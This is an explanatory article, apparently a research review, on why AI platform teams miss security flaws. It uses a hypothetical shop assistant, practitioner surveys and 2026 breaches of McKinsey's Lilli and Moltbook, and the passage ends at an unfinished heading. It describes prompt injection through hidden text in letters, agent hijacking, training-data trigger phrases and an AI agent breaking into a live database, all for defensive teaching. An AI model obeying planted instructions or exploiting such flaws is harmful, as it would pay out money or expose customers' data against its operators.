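# The security skills gap in AI platform teams and how to close it before launch

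## What security review involves on an AI platform

An AI platform is a product built around a machine-learning model. It also includes interfaces, databases, user accounts, stored prompts, data pipelines and connected tools. In an adversarial security review, people examine the platform's design or the running system to find ways an attacker could misuse it. Few machine-learning courses teach this work, and a team can be very good at building models even if no one on it has done a security review. A project's security skills gap is the difference between the security expertise it needs and the expertise its team has or can get in time.

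Security review of an AI platform requires expertise from two fields. Ordinary software security is decades old and deals with logins, databases and servers. The newer field of adversarial machine learning deals with attacks on the model itself and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, but it covers only attacks on the model. A reviewer has to cover both, because an attacker will take whichever route is easier.

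### An example platform

A hypothetical online furniture shop has a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question into the public chat box, the shop's server looks up that customer's documents (orders, invoices, letters of complaint) in a database and adds the relevant ones to the model's input alongside the question. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from records that were not in its training data. The input begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the shop keeps in its own storage. It tells the model to be polite, stick to furniture, and approve refunds up to £200 without a manager. The model, which the shop rents from an AI company, then writes a reply or calls the refund tool, a small program that sends money back to a customer's card.

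Anyone can send the chat box any text, as often as they like, and many attacks on models need no other access. Someone can also misuse it to run up the shop's bill with the AI company or slow the service for everyone else.

The database holds every customer's name, address and purchases, which an identity thief would want. Outsiders can also add text of their choosing to it by sending the shop a letter of complaint, which the model will later process.

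An attacker who read the system prompt would learn the £200 limit and which circumstances unlock a refund. Extracting the prompt is often easy. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of model and dataset. Changing the stored prompt would be much worse for the shop, since one edit alters how the assistant treats every customer and can be made without touching the model or the code.

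This attacker wants the refund tool because it pays out cash, and wants the model mostly as a way to reach the other parts of the system. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, studied similar web applications and concluded that the model usually carries the attacker's influence into databases and tools that accept its output without checking it, rather than creating the underlying flaw itself.

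### The flaws reviewers look for

Authentication checks who a user is, and authorisation checks what that user may read or do. Suppose a customer logs in and asks the assistant about a neighbour's order. Authentication has worked, but if the server fetches the order for any number the model passes to it, authorisation is missing and every customer can read every order. The server has to check each request against the logged-in customer's identity, because users can claim to be anyone in the chat.

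Programs use SQL to send commands to most databases. If a program builds a command by pasting in a customer's text, the customer can type text that the database runs as a command. This attack is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Models can bring the problem back, because on some platforms the model writes the SQL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe research on a chatbot whose database account could read every table and run any statement. An outsider could get the entire table of users by asking for it in plain English.

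Row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which records each user may read or change, would have contained that. If a rule limits customers to rows with their own customer number, the same request returns only the asker's own row, however the query was produced. The rule works only if the database can tell which customer is asking. Many teams connect the whole application through a single account with full privileges, which usually bypasses the rules.

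Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat box. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in something the model will process later, such as a complaint letter with white text on a white page telling the assistant to approve a full refund.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the resemblance between the two attacks is misleading. A programmer can make a database keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and special training reduce the chance that planted text will work, but David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the vulnerability. He advises teams to assume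 that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the furniture shop, that means asking what a stranger could do with the refund tool. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team are a little more hopeful in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). They expect layers of defence to largely control prompt injection without eliminating it, as happened with the buffer overflow, an old memory flaw.

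Adversarial machine learning covers several further attacks, and how much they matter to the shop depends on what it builds:

- Evasion is the alteration of an input so that a model misjudges it. If the shop adds a model that assesses photographs of damaged goods, a customer might doctor a picture of a sound chair so that the model classes it as broken.
- Poisoning is the corruption of training data. If the shop trains its model further on past chats, customers have written part of the training set, and one of them could plant a phrase that later triggers a chosen behaviour.
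- Privacy attacks recover training data from a model, or establish whether a particular person's record was in it. A model that the shop has trained on customers' letters may repeat an address from one.
- Model extraction is the use of many queries to work out a model's parameters or to build a working imitation. The loss falls mainly on the AI company, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, since knowledge of the model makes stronger ones possible.

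Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic, hand-written attacks often work as well as attacks that require calculations using the model's internals, and sometimes better. The research literature on these attacks is heavily mathematical, so it can give a team the wrong idea of who its likely attackers are.

### Five kinds of review

A design review examines the architecture, ideally before anyone builds it. Reviewers ask how the parts could interact in unexpected ways and where someone could corrupt or intercept the data passing between them. On the support assistant, they would notice that a single database account has unrestricted access and that the £200 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt. A review done before the build cannot find coding mistakes.

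A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, by what routes, and what stops them. One line of the shop's threat model might list refund money as the target, a customer with a genuine account as the attacker, hidden text in a letter as the route, and no current defence. The last entry is the useful one because it shows where a defence is missing. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working back to the routes, because this keeps the threat model tied to things that could really happen.

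In a code review, people or tools read the source code. This is the way to find a query that pastes in a customer's words, or a web page that skips the authorisation check. It will not show how the model responds to a letter written to trick it, because no line of code contains that behaviour, and it can easily miss a protection that someone has switched off in the live database.

In a penetration test, specialists attack the running system within a scope and period agreed with its owner. They might log in as one customer and try to open another's invoices. If they succeed, they prove that the flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it, which a code review often cannot do. The test does not examine anything outside the agreed scope.

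Red teaming is broader than testing a list of components. A red team acts as the system's attackers, with the owner's permission, and generally works towards a goal. For example, a team told to obtain a refund for a sofa it never bought might combine a planted letter, a leaked system prompt and a phone call to the shop's staff. The name comes from a Prussian war game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). The paper argues that AI red teaming has shrunk to hunting for flaws in models, when it should question the whole system and the assumptions behind it. This matters to buyers because an "AI red team" exercise may turn out to be a week of coaxing the chatbot into offensive remarks, which would not reveal a flaw that lets any customer read any invoice.

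### Why model evaluation is no substitute

Machine-learning teams do test their work, often very thoroughly. Their usual method is evaluation, which means running the model on a set of questions and counting the acceptable answers. If the support assistant handles 98% of 2,000 typical customer questions well, that is a sound estimate of how well it will handle the next ordinary question. But the figure is an average over inputs the team expected, and an attacker searches for the worst input and can ignore all the others. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, and report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do badly in the worst case.

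Averages can mislead even when every test is an attack. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried to hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, into doing five different things. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from well below that to well above it. The average also gave sending a harmless email the same weight as stealing a user's files.

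Now suppose the shop installs a filter that stops 99.9% of attacks. If each attempt is independent of the rest, the chance that the filter stops all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

about 63%. In general, an attack that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this filter the attacker's odds pass one half at the 693rd attempt, and a short script can send that many messages in an afternoon.

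Real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates the risk from an attacker who just repeats the same approach. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for two models under one attempt and under fifteen. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen, where independence would predict about 3%. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%, against a prediction of about 38%. This is probably because some targets fail early while others resist every attempt, so later attempts are mostly against the resistant ones.

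An attacker who learns from failed attempts is much more likely to succeed. They find out which wording sets off the filter and which gets a partial answer, so their next attempt has a better chance. Suppose the attacker's chance of success begins at 0.1% per try and doubles after every hundred failures. After 400 tries, the probability of at least one success is 78%, compared with 33% for someone who learns nothing. The doubling is made up, but experiments show the same effect. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%, on tasks they had held back while designing.

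Defences that stop fixed attacks have long tended to fail once attackers adapt to them. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes earlier research on misleading inputs in which ten published detection methods all failed once attackers targeted what each one measured. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three when the attack could adapt. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low failure rates on a standard test failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. The 50% figure comes from a small open model and 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, so it does not predict the failure rate of a typical product.

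An attacker also doesn't have to practise on the shop's own website, where somebody might notice. They can practise elsewhere and arrive with an attack that already works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) analysed more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones too.

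Opus 5 resisted browser-based injection in all 129 scenarios of one test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026). Zero failures in 129 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of a little over 2% on similar scenarios. The result also depends on the setting as much as on the model. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards. A shop that rents a model with an excellent score therefore still knows little about how well its own assistant will resist injection when it works with the shop's letters, database and refund tool.

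The shop most needs to know what happens after an attack gets past the filter. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If the refund tool rejects any refund above £200 and any order the logged-in customer did not pay for, an attacker who succeeds on the 693rd message gets at most a small refund on his own furniture. That check would be in the shop's code, so evaluating the model will not show whether it exists.

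## Why skilled machine-learning and product teams miss security flaws

A team can build the furniture shop's assistant well and still leave out the check on refunds. Five studies published between 2020 and 2023 help explain why. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, asked 21 practitioners what stops them from defending their models. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, most of them large. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) studied start-ups in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. The other two are online surveys: *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* by Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022).

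| Study | Method | Participants | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each organisation | 28 organisations, 18 with over 1,000 staff | No start-ups; mostly security-sensitive fields |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Online questionnaire, July to October 2020 | 83 practitioners | Unpaid volunteers, mostly in Europe and early in their careers |
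| Bieringer and colleagues | Interviews of about 40 minutes, with a drawing task | 15 people at European start-ups | No firm with 200 staff or more; most participants had a PhD |
| Grosse and colleagues | Anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions | 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries | Self-reported knowledge; about 35 were academics with no industry experience |
| Mink and colleagues | Interviews of about 80 minutes | 21 data scientists and engineers | Mostly young, male freelancers; self-reported practice |

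None of the five studies drew a random sample, so they are better evidence that a cause exists than of how common it is. Their samples are also biased in different directions. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 1,471 people opened the link and 94 finished, of whom 83 remained after the researchers removed students. Those who finished were probably more interested in security than their colleagues, so actual knowledge may be lower than the survey suggests. Mink and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving security out of their advertisement. But apart from one acquaintance, whose pilot interview they kept, they recruited participants through Upwork, a site for freelancers, who may not know who handles security at a client's firm.

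Kumar and colleagues give two versions of one of their main figures. In their introduction, they write that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In their results section, they give 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The larger figure counts those three as lacking tools, so 22 of 25 is the one to use. The paper's table of organisation types also adds up to 29 rather than 28.

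All five studies predate today's AI agents. Most participants built models that predict or classify. Mink and colleagues, for example, interviewed people whose models forecast sales, sorted photographs of faulty parts or estimated property values. The questions were mainly about attacks on such models, and only partly about logins and databases. The findings on how teams learn and divide work probably apply better to a chatbot team than the findings on particular attacks do.

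### What practitioners had never been taught

Mink and colleagues asked participants first about their education and current projects, then about security in general, and only at the end about adversarial machine learning, which they defined for everyone. Nearly half of the participants had not known of it, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

Lack of exposure was the first of three barriers the researchers identified. Machine learning produces more new research than anyone can read, so participants learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which seldom included attacks on models. Only one participant, a defence contractor, recalled being assigned a task that involved them, and even there the team had to convince its data suppliers that the threat was real. Employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing. The three participants who had encountered model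 attacks at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a concrete defence. Nobody had come across the subject in an online course, although many had learned much of their machine learning that way.

The remaining sources were research papers, which several participants found hard to understand and apply, and podcasts, which tended to describe the break-in but not the remedy. Participants usually picked up new topics from colleagues, but only the defence contractor had colleagues who specialised in securing models. One engineer's company held lunchtime talks to spread unfamiliar ideas between teams, but he said nobody had ever given one on security. He also regarded computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields".

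The surveys are consistent with this. Boenisch and colleagues described four attacks in plain words, in case respondents knew them by other names, but 24% had never heard of any of them. Only 30% had learned about machine-learning security or privacy at university, compared with 73% in practice and 67% through private study. Awareness correlated moderately with years of experience (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but had no measurable relationship with level of degree.

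Sixty-five percent of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but this opinion had almost no relation to how much they knew (a correlation of 0.07). A team's concern about security is therefore a poor sign that it can do the work.

Few people know both machine learning and security, and a reviewer needs both. In Grosse and colleagues' sample, 82% said they were knowledgeable about machine learning, 35% about security and 29% about adversarial machine learning. Only 17% claimed knowledge of all three, and nobody tested these claims.

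Security specialists, in turn, lack machine-learning knowledge. Kumar and colleagues found working knowledge of adversarial machine learning at only 5 of the 28 organisations they studied. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted adversarial attacks because large companies had published them. Some organisations that rented their models expected the provider to have dealt with such attacks. If the furniture shop's machine-learning team trusts its security department, and the department trusts the AI company, all three may believe that someone has examined the assistant when nobody has.

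Teaching has improved since then, at least in some places. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes a course in which students get an agent to run commands on a computer by planting a poisoned document where the agent will retrieve it. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) pairs a survey of 12 experts with a hacking exercise for learners. Neither paper shows how many of the people now building AI platforms have had such training.

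### Judging a risk without the means to measure it

The second barrier that Mink and colleagues found was assessment. Practitioners constantly tested their models for accuracy, but only one had deliberately evaluated a model's resistance to attack. One data scientist came close by promising colleagues a treat if they could break his model. That is a good way to find inputs that nobody thought of, such as negative numbers or strange formats, but it is much less likely to find an input that someone has calculated from the model's previous answers.

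None of the 21 monitored their running models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or waited for customers to complain. These methods might reveal that someone had corrupted the training data, but only after the damage was done. If a customer got one doctored photograph accepted, the model's average accuracy would barely change.

Even participants who understood the idea of an attack could misjudge who was able to carry it out. One worked for a contractor that let other companies' programs query its models through an API. An attacker could construct misleading inputs by sending queries through the API and studying the replies, but the participant thought the attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. A manager in banking believed that the security team would stop an attack before it reached his models. That team could keep out intruders, but a client authorized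 to query a model might use those queries to extract private training data.

Both men's reasoning made sense for ordinary security, where an attacker usually has to get into a system first. Bieringer and colleagues heard the same reasoning in their interviews. One participant started discussing misleading inputs but ended up talking about access keys. Another thought an outsider would have to log in to the company's computers to learn whose records were in the training data.

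Nine of the 15 also believed they already had something in place that worked as a defence. A few start-ups did, by accident. They had people checking the data or retrained their models regularly to improve quality, which also makes certain attacks harder. A team that doesn't know these practices protect its system can easily drop them when it finds a cheaper way to get the same quality.

But the start-up staff had the advantage of a wider view than many academic researchers. Researchers who study attacks usually examine one model in isolation, while 11 of the 15 staff described a sequence of steps around the model and some drew the whole product. This matters even more for language-model products. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that many of their practical failures come from familiar problems such as weak input checks and excessive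 privileges. The people who built the furniture shop's assistant know better than any outsider which database account it uses, but they may never have asked what an attacker could do with that account.

A team cannot easily buy a tool to make up for its lack of security skills. According to *ThreMoLIA* (2025), the usual threat-modeling software itself requires security skills and manual work, and its makers have not adapted it to language models.

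### Security as somebody else's job

Company structure was the third barrier. When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, one participant named the security programmer and another the web developers. A third said "the security guys or the IT guys", and a fourth thought the company's owner would be held responsible for a breach. Others said that nobody was responsible or that nobody cared. Only one participant reported a dedicated team.

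The banking manager had never worked on a project with his company's information security team. Machine-learning teams were also often cut off from each other. Data scientists did not know how their data had been gathered, and the engineers who gathered it did not know which models would use it. One participant trained models on whatever data the client sent, without knowing whether anyone had checked it.

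This separation matters because a single attack can cross all the boundaries between teams. Suppose someone plants a trigger phrase in the furniture shop's old chats. One team collects the chats, a second trains a model on them, and a third runs the assistant, which misbehaves when the phrase appears. The third team can see the misbehavior but has no access to the chats that caused it, and the first team had no reason to look for the phrase when it could have removed it.

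Larger employers seem to have this problem too. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of every size where nobody was responsible for securing models, though their sample is too small to show that size makes no difference. All 28 organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, and all six were large organisations or government bodies.

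When security is nobody's job, the outcome depends on who is on the team. One engineer interviewed by Mink and colleagues removed private information from a dataset without being asked, because he thought someone should. Others said they followed the company's rules and did nothing more. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and concluded that security still depends largely on individual awareness. The review relies partly on the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, so it is only weak evidence that the pattern has lasted.

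### Why features win over precautions

Managers have little incentive to clear up who is responsible for security, because their incentives mostly favor new features. A new feature has a launch date, customers can see it, and a product manager can count its users. None of this is true of a breach that did not happen. If the furniture shop goes a year without a breach, its managers cannot tell whether their precautions worked or nobody tried to get in.

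Managers learn little about the value of security work by waiting to see whether a breach happens. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, and a month of security work would cut this to 5%. The chance of five years without a serious breach is 0.90^5, or 59%, if the team skips the work and 0.95^5, or 77%, if it does the work. Although the work halves the annual risk, the most likely outcome either way is that no serious breach happens. Managers can, however, see the month's delay in the schedule immediately.

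When Bieringer and colleagues asked companies which goals were on their AI checklists, 13 of 14 listed performance and six listed security. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, one engineer said that short projects left "no time nor energy" for defences. A defence contractor thought that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists. Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant expected customers to accept the lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse, but another, who worked on financial predictions, said the bank would not because errors cost it money. AI coding assistants add to the pressure because developers use them to save time, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) points out that checking the results for security uses up the time saved.

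Companies seem to adopt more AI security measures after an incident. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations had more protective measures in place if someone had already circumvented their AI systems, if respondents expected an attack, or if their models had been in use for longer. The size of the organisation did not predict the number of measures. The survey cannot prove that incidents prompt companies to add protection, because an organisation with better safeguards is also more likely to notice that someone has got round them.

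### What builders of agents say

Few of the existing interviews with people who build language-model products concentrate on security. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful interviews, each about an hour long, with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them worked on agents for users, in areas such as customer support and IT. Participants ranked five risks to their own product, then took one that their team had tried to reduce and described its causes, its consequences and the controls against each.

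These developers knew much more about attacks than those in the earlier samples. Ten raised the risk that an agent might misuse or damage connected systems, and 14 worried about leaks of personal or company information. One had found in testing that an attacker could use the agent to take complete control of its host machine. The sample partly explains this awareness, because Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already dealt with risks in their products. IBM also had an ethics board and governance tools for AI. Developers at a small firm building its first agent would probably be less aware of these risks.

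Even so, the same barriers appear. Nine developers said that agents were too new for their organisation to have settled practices, expertise or responsibilities. One said they had "zero resources available", and another said that few senior colleagues had built agents before. Ten had trouble assessing risks, often because they lacked realistic examples to test on. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their role. One agent depended on another team's vulnerable tool. That team did not prioritise fixing it, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

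The competition between security and features is clearer here than in the older studies. Twenty-two of the 35 said that controls added engineering costs, including upkeep after launch. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, ten a conflict with business priorities and nine a lack of time. Part of the conflict is inherent in the product, because an agent is useful when it can act on its own with many tools, and most ways of making it safer remove some of those tools or some of its independence. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product becomes.

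Developers prioritized risks that threatened the agent's work, user adoption or regulatory compliance, or that conflicted with the client's wishes. Security risks can get priority this way if a client asks about them. One developer ranked leaks of personal data to outside tools highly because clients always raised them. Developers don't get this prompting for flaws that clients don't think to ask about.

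In the ranking exercise, developers also tended to move a risk up the list when they did not understand how to fix it and down when the fix looked straightforward, which Lee and colleagues call counterintuitive. This may explain why a capable team spends weeks on prompt injection but postpones adding a missing authorisation check, since everyone knows how to add one later. The study did not follow products to launch, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

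Some of the controls that teams put in place had weaknesses that a security specialist would probably have spotted. Developers often wrote an agent's permissions into its prompt, as the furniture shop did with its £200 limit, and eight worried that the agent might break such rules. One concluded that these constraints "are not really constraints". Seventeen said that their controls behaved inconsistently, often because the control was itself a language model. Nine did tie the agent's access to the user's own permissions or restrict which tools it could call, much as they would have in ordinary software.

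Other recent interview studies cover related topics but do not focus on security. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes how 20 people at 12 organisations develop agents for software engineering and what skills they need. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports on interviews with AI developers in Europe about privacy. A study as focused on security as that of Mink and colleagues, with builders of language-model products at many companies, would better test whether their three barriers still hold.

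### Whether the neglect is rational

A team that spends its time on features instead of defences could be making a sensible economic choice rather than failing, because defences cost money and attacks on models seem to be rare. Appel also describes the choice of defences as partly an economic one.

The best support for this argument comes from a survey by Grosse and colleagues. Of 139 respondents, 24 (17%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but this figure overstates attacks on models. The researchers read the descriptions and found that only five concerned a model, of which three involved misleading inputs and two involved corrupted training data. Six were data breaches, four had nothing to do with machine learning (hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency, for example), and nine were too vague to classify. Two of the five model incidents were errors by self-driving vehicles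 that the respondents doubted were deliberate. That leaves three of the 139 respondents, about 2%, who described an intentional attack on a model.

Many respondents also had good reasons for calling an attack irrelevant. Fourteen said that no outsider could reach their training data. One organisation trained only on data from its own clinical studies, and others thought nobody could profit from the attack. Seven of the 15 start-up staff interviewed by Bieringer and colleagues doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. The researchers accept that harmful attacks may still have been rare.

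The argument can be put as a comparison. A defence is worth buying if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where C is its yearly cost, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of a successful attack without and with it, and L is the loss from one attack. Take some invented figures for the furniture shop. Hardening its photograph model costs £8,000 a year and cuts the chance of an attack from 3% to 1.5%, and an attack would cost £50,000. The expected saving is £750, so the shop should leave the model alone. Now take an authorisation check on customers' orders. It costs £300 and cuts the chance of a breach from 5% to almost nothing, and a breach would cost £200,000. The expected saving is about £10,000.

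Because attacks on models are rare, teams can justify going without expensive defences against them, but not skipping ordinary security. Respondents to Grosse and colleagues already considered ordinary security the more pressing worry. When asked about their main security challenge in AI, they mentioned conventional problems such as access control 35 times and attacks on models 21 times.

The comparison also needs a believable value for p₀, and the teams in these studies had little to base one on. None of the participants interviewed by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks, and Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect them. If teams notice only one attack in five, five known attacks mean 25 actual ones, but nobody knows the real proportion. Mink and colleagues point to documented cases, including one in which criminals fooled the facial recognition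 of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers. These cases prove that attacks happen but give little indication of how often.

People's estimates of risk also vary with what they know. Grosse and colleagues found that respondents who claimed knowledge of adversarial machine learning were more worried about attacks and had more protective measures in place, although they were no more likely to have experienced a circumvention. Perhaps they understood the danger better, or perhaps people who study attacks come to overrate them. But five respondents dismissed misleading inputs by citing the quality of their training data, which such an attack does not affect, so they had plainly misunderstood the question. A team's lack of worry may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the risk rather than a decision to accept it.

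The size of L also depends on whose losses it includes. If the furniture shop leaks its customers' addresses, part of the harm falls on the customers, and a manager who counts only the shop's own costs will spend too little on security from the customers' point of view. Regulation can correct some of this underspending. Eleven of the developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues ranked risks by their legal or financial consequences.

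Language models have weakened the argument further since 2022. An attacker needs no technical skill to plant an instruction in a letter and may gain a refund or a customer's file, whereas misleading a classifier often took some skill and brought little reward. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), Microsoft's security response centre counts indirect prompt injection among the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. This covers only the incidents Microsoft knows of and does not measure how likely a particular product is to suffer one. Even so, it makes a survey of predictive models from 2022 a poor guide to the risk of an agent with access to money.

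Mink and colleagues do not ask companies to defend against everything either. They note that today's defences may not last and recommend preparing to respond to attacks. Their first technical suggestion is lightweight monitoring, which hardly affects a model's performance and would provide some of the missing evidence on how often attacks occur. They also want companies to name someone responsible for handling attacks on models, set aside time for security checks during development and encourage security advocates within machine-learning teams. A company that cannot afford a specialist could at least have someone on its security team learn more about machine learning. They would also like universities to teach machine-learning security to undergraduates, and the makers of popular libraries to build in defences, because several participants said they would look there first.

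The study did not test any of these measures, and the evidence for advocates comes from ordinary software teams. Mink and colleagues also caution, based on earlier research on such teams, that other developers may stop seeing security as their concern once a company has a designated security expert.

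## Which flaws are found in launched AI platforms

Flaws that outsiders find after launch are a better guide to what a team missed than interviews, in which developers can describe only the risks they know about. There are detailed accounts of three cases from 2026: an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, a social network for AI agents, and a series of hacking tests that Anthropic ran on its own models. In the same year, security firms scanned hundreds of thousands of websites for a few common mistakes, and academics reviewed a year of published security advisories. Most of the flaws found were of types that existed before language models.

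### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, answers consultants' questions from the firm's own research. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, had an AI agent try to break into Lilli without a password or any inside information. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that within two hours the agent could read and change everything in the live database.

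The agent started from the documentation of Lilli's endpoints, the web addresses at which the platform accepts requests from other programs. McKinsey had left this documentation on the open internet. It listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login.

One of the 22 endpoints recorded users' searches in the database. A request to it consists of named fields, such as "query" with the value "retail pricing". McKinsey's developers had parameterised the values, but their code inserted the field names directly into the SQL. Ordinary users never see those names, but an attacker who writes the request by hand can change them to anything. The agent found its own field names repeated in the database's error messages and recognised a SQL injection flaw. It then made fifteen attempts, learning more about the query from each error, until the database returned real data.

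Parameterised queries protect values but not the names of tables or columns, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*. A developer who uses this standard defence against SQL injection can therefore still leave those names open to attack. CodeWall reports that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed this flaw. The usual remedy is to check each name against a fixed list of allowed ones.

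The agent also found a missing authorisation check, the kind of flaw that would let one of the shop's customers open another customer's order. Combining this flaw with the SQL injection let the agent read individual employees' search histories.

CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts within reach. In the same database, it found 95 configurations containing Lilli's system prompts and model settings, and it warned that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single command. Consultants would then have kept trusting an assistant that gave subtly wrong financial advice or included confidential details in its answers. A security director quoted by the technology news site The Stack refers to "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall does not describe changing any of them, so the claim that all 95 were writable is an inference from the agent's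 access to the database.

McKinsey told The Stack that it had fixed the vulnerability within hours and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. This does not directly contradict CodeWall. Someone can count the rows in a table without reading them, and CodeWall says it took only what it needed to confirm each flaw and its extent. McKinsey referred only to clients' information, and did not dispute the counts or mention employees' accounts.

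The counts are still CodeWall's own claims. D'Angelo notes that the company did not publish the exact inputs its agent used, so outsiders cannot verify every number or step. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, wild exaggeration is less likely, but that account also comes from CodeWall. D'Angelo considers the general shape of the attack well supported, and McKinsey's quick repairs are consistent with that. He co-founded Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, so both he and Price have a commercial interest in the subject.

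### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder announced that AI had written all of its code, a practice known as vibe coding. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors would and gained access to the whole database within minutes.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains how the site Moltbook left its database open to anyone. Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets web pages query them directly. A site with its own server can check each request before it reaches the database, but on a site like Moltbook the database has to do the checking. The web page carries a key that identifies the project, and anyone can read this key in the page's code. Supabase intends the key to be public, because row-level security is supposed to decide what each visitor may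 see. Moltbook had no row-level security rules, so the public key worked like an administrator's password.

Wiz confirmed this by requesting the names and secret tokens of a few agents. The database returned them, whereas with rules in place it would have returned an empty list or an error. Anyone holding a token could post as that agent. The flaw exposed about 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Some of those messages contained keys to accounts with other companies, so Moltbook's mistake put those accounts at risk too.

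The researchers could also write to the database, and proved it by changing the title of a live post. Such edits would amount to vandalism on most social networks, but they are more dangerous on Moltbook because thousands of agents take in the posts as part of their input. An attacker could have planted a prompt injection in a popular post and reached many of them at once.

The repairs took just under three hours. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and the team closed three tables by 23:29 and four more at 00:13. Wiz then discovered that strangers could still edit posts, which the team stopped at 00:44. At 00:50 Wiz found three more exposed tables, one of them with over 29,000 email addresses, and the team closed those at 01:00. Each time, the team could add a rule quickly once Wiz had pointed to the problem, but until the end nobody had tested every table for both reading and writing.

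A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the flaw independently at about the same time.

### Anthropic's test machines

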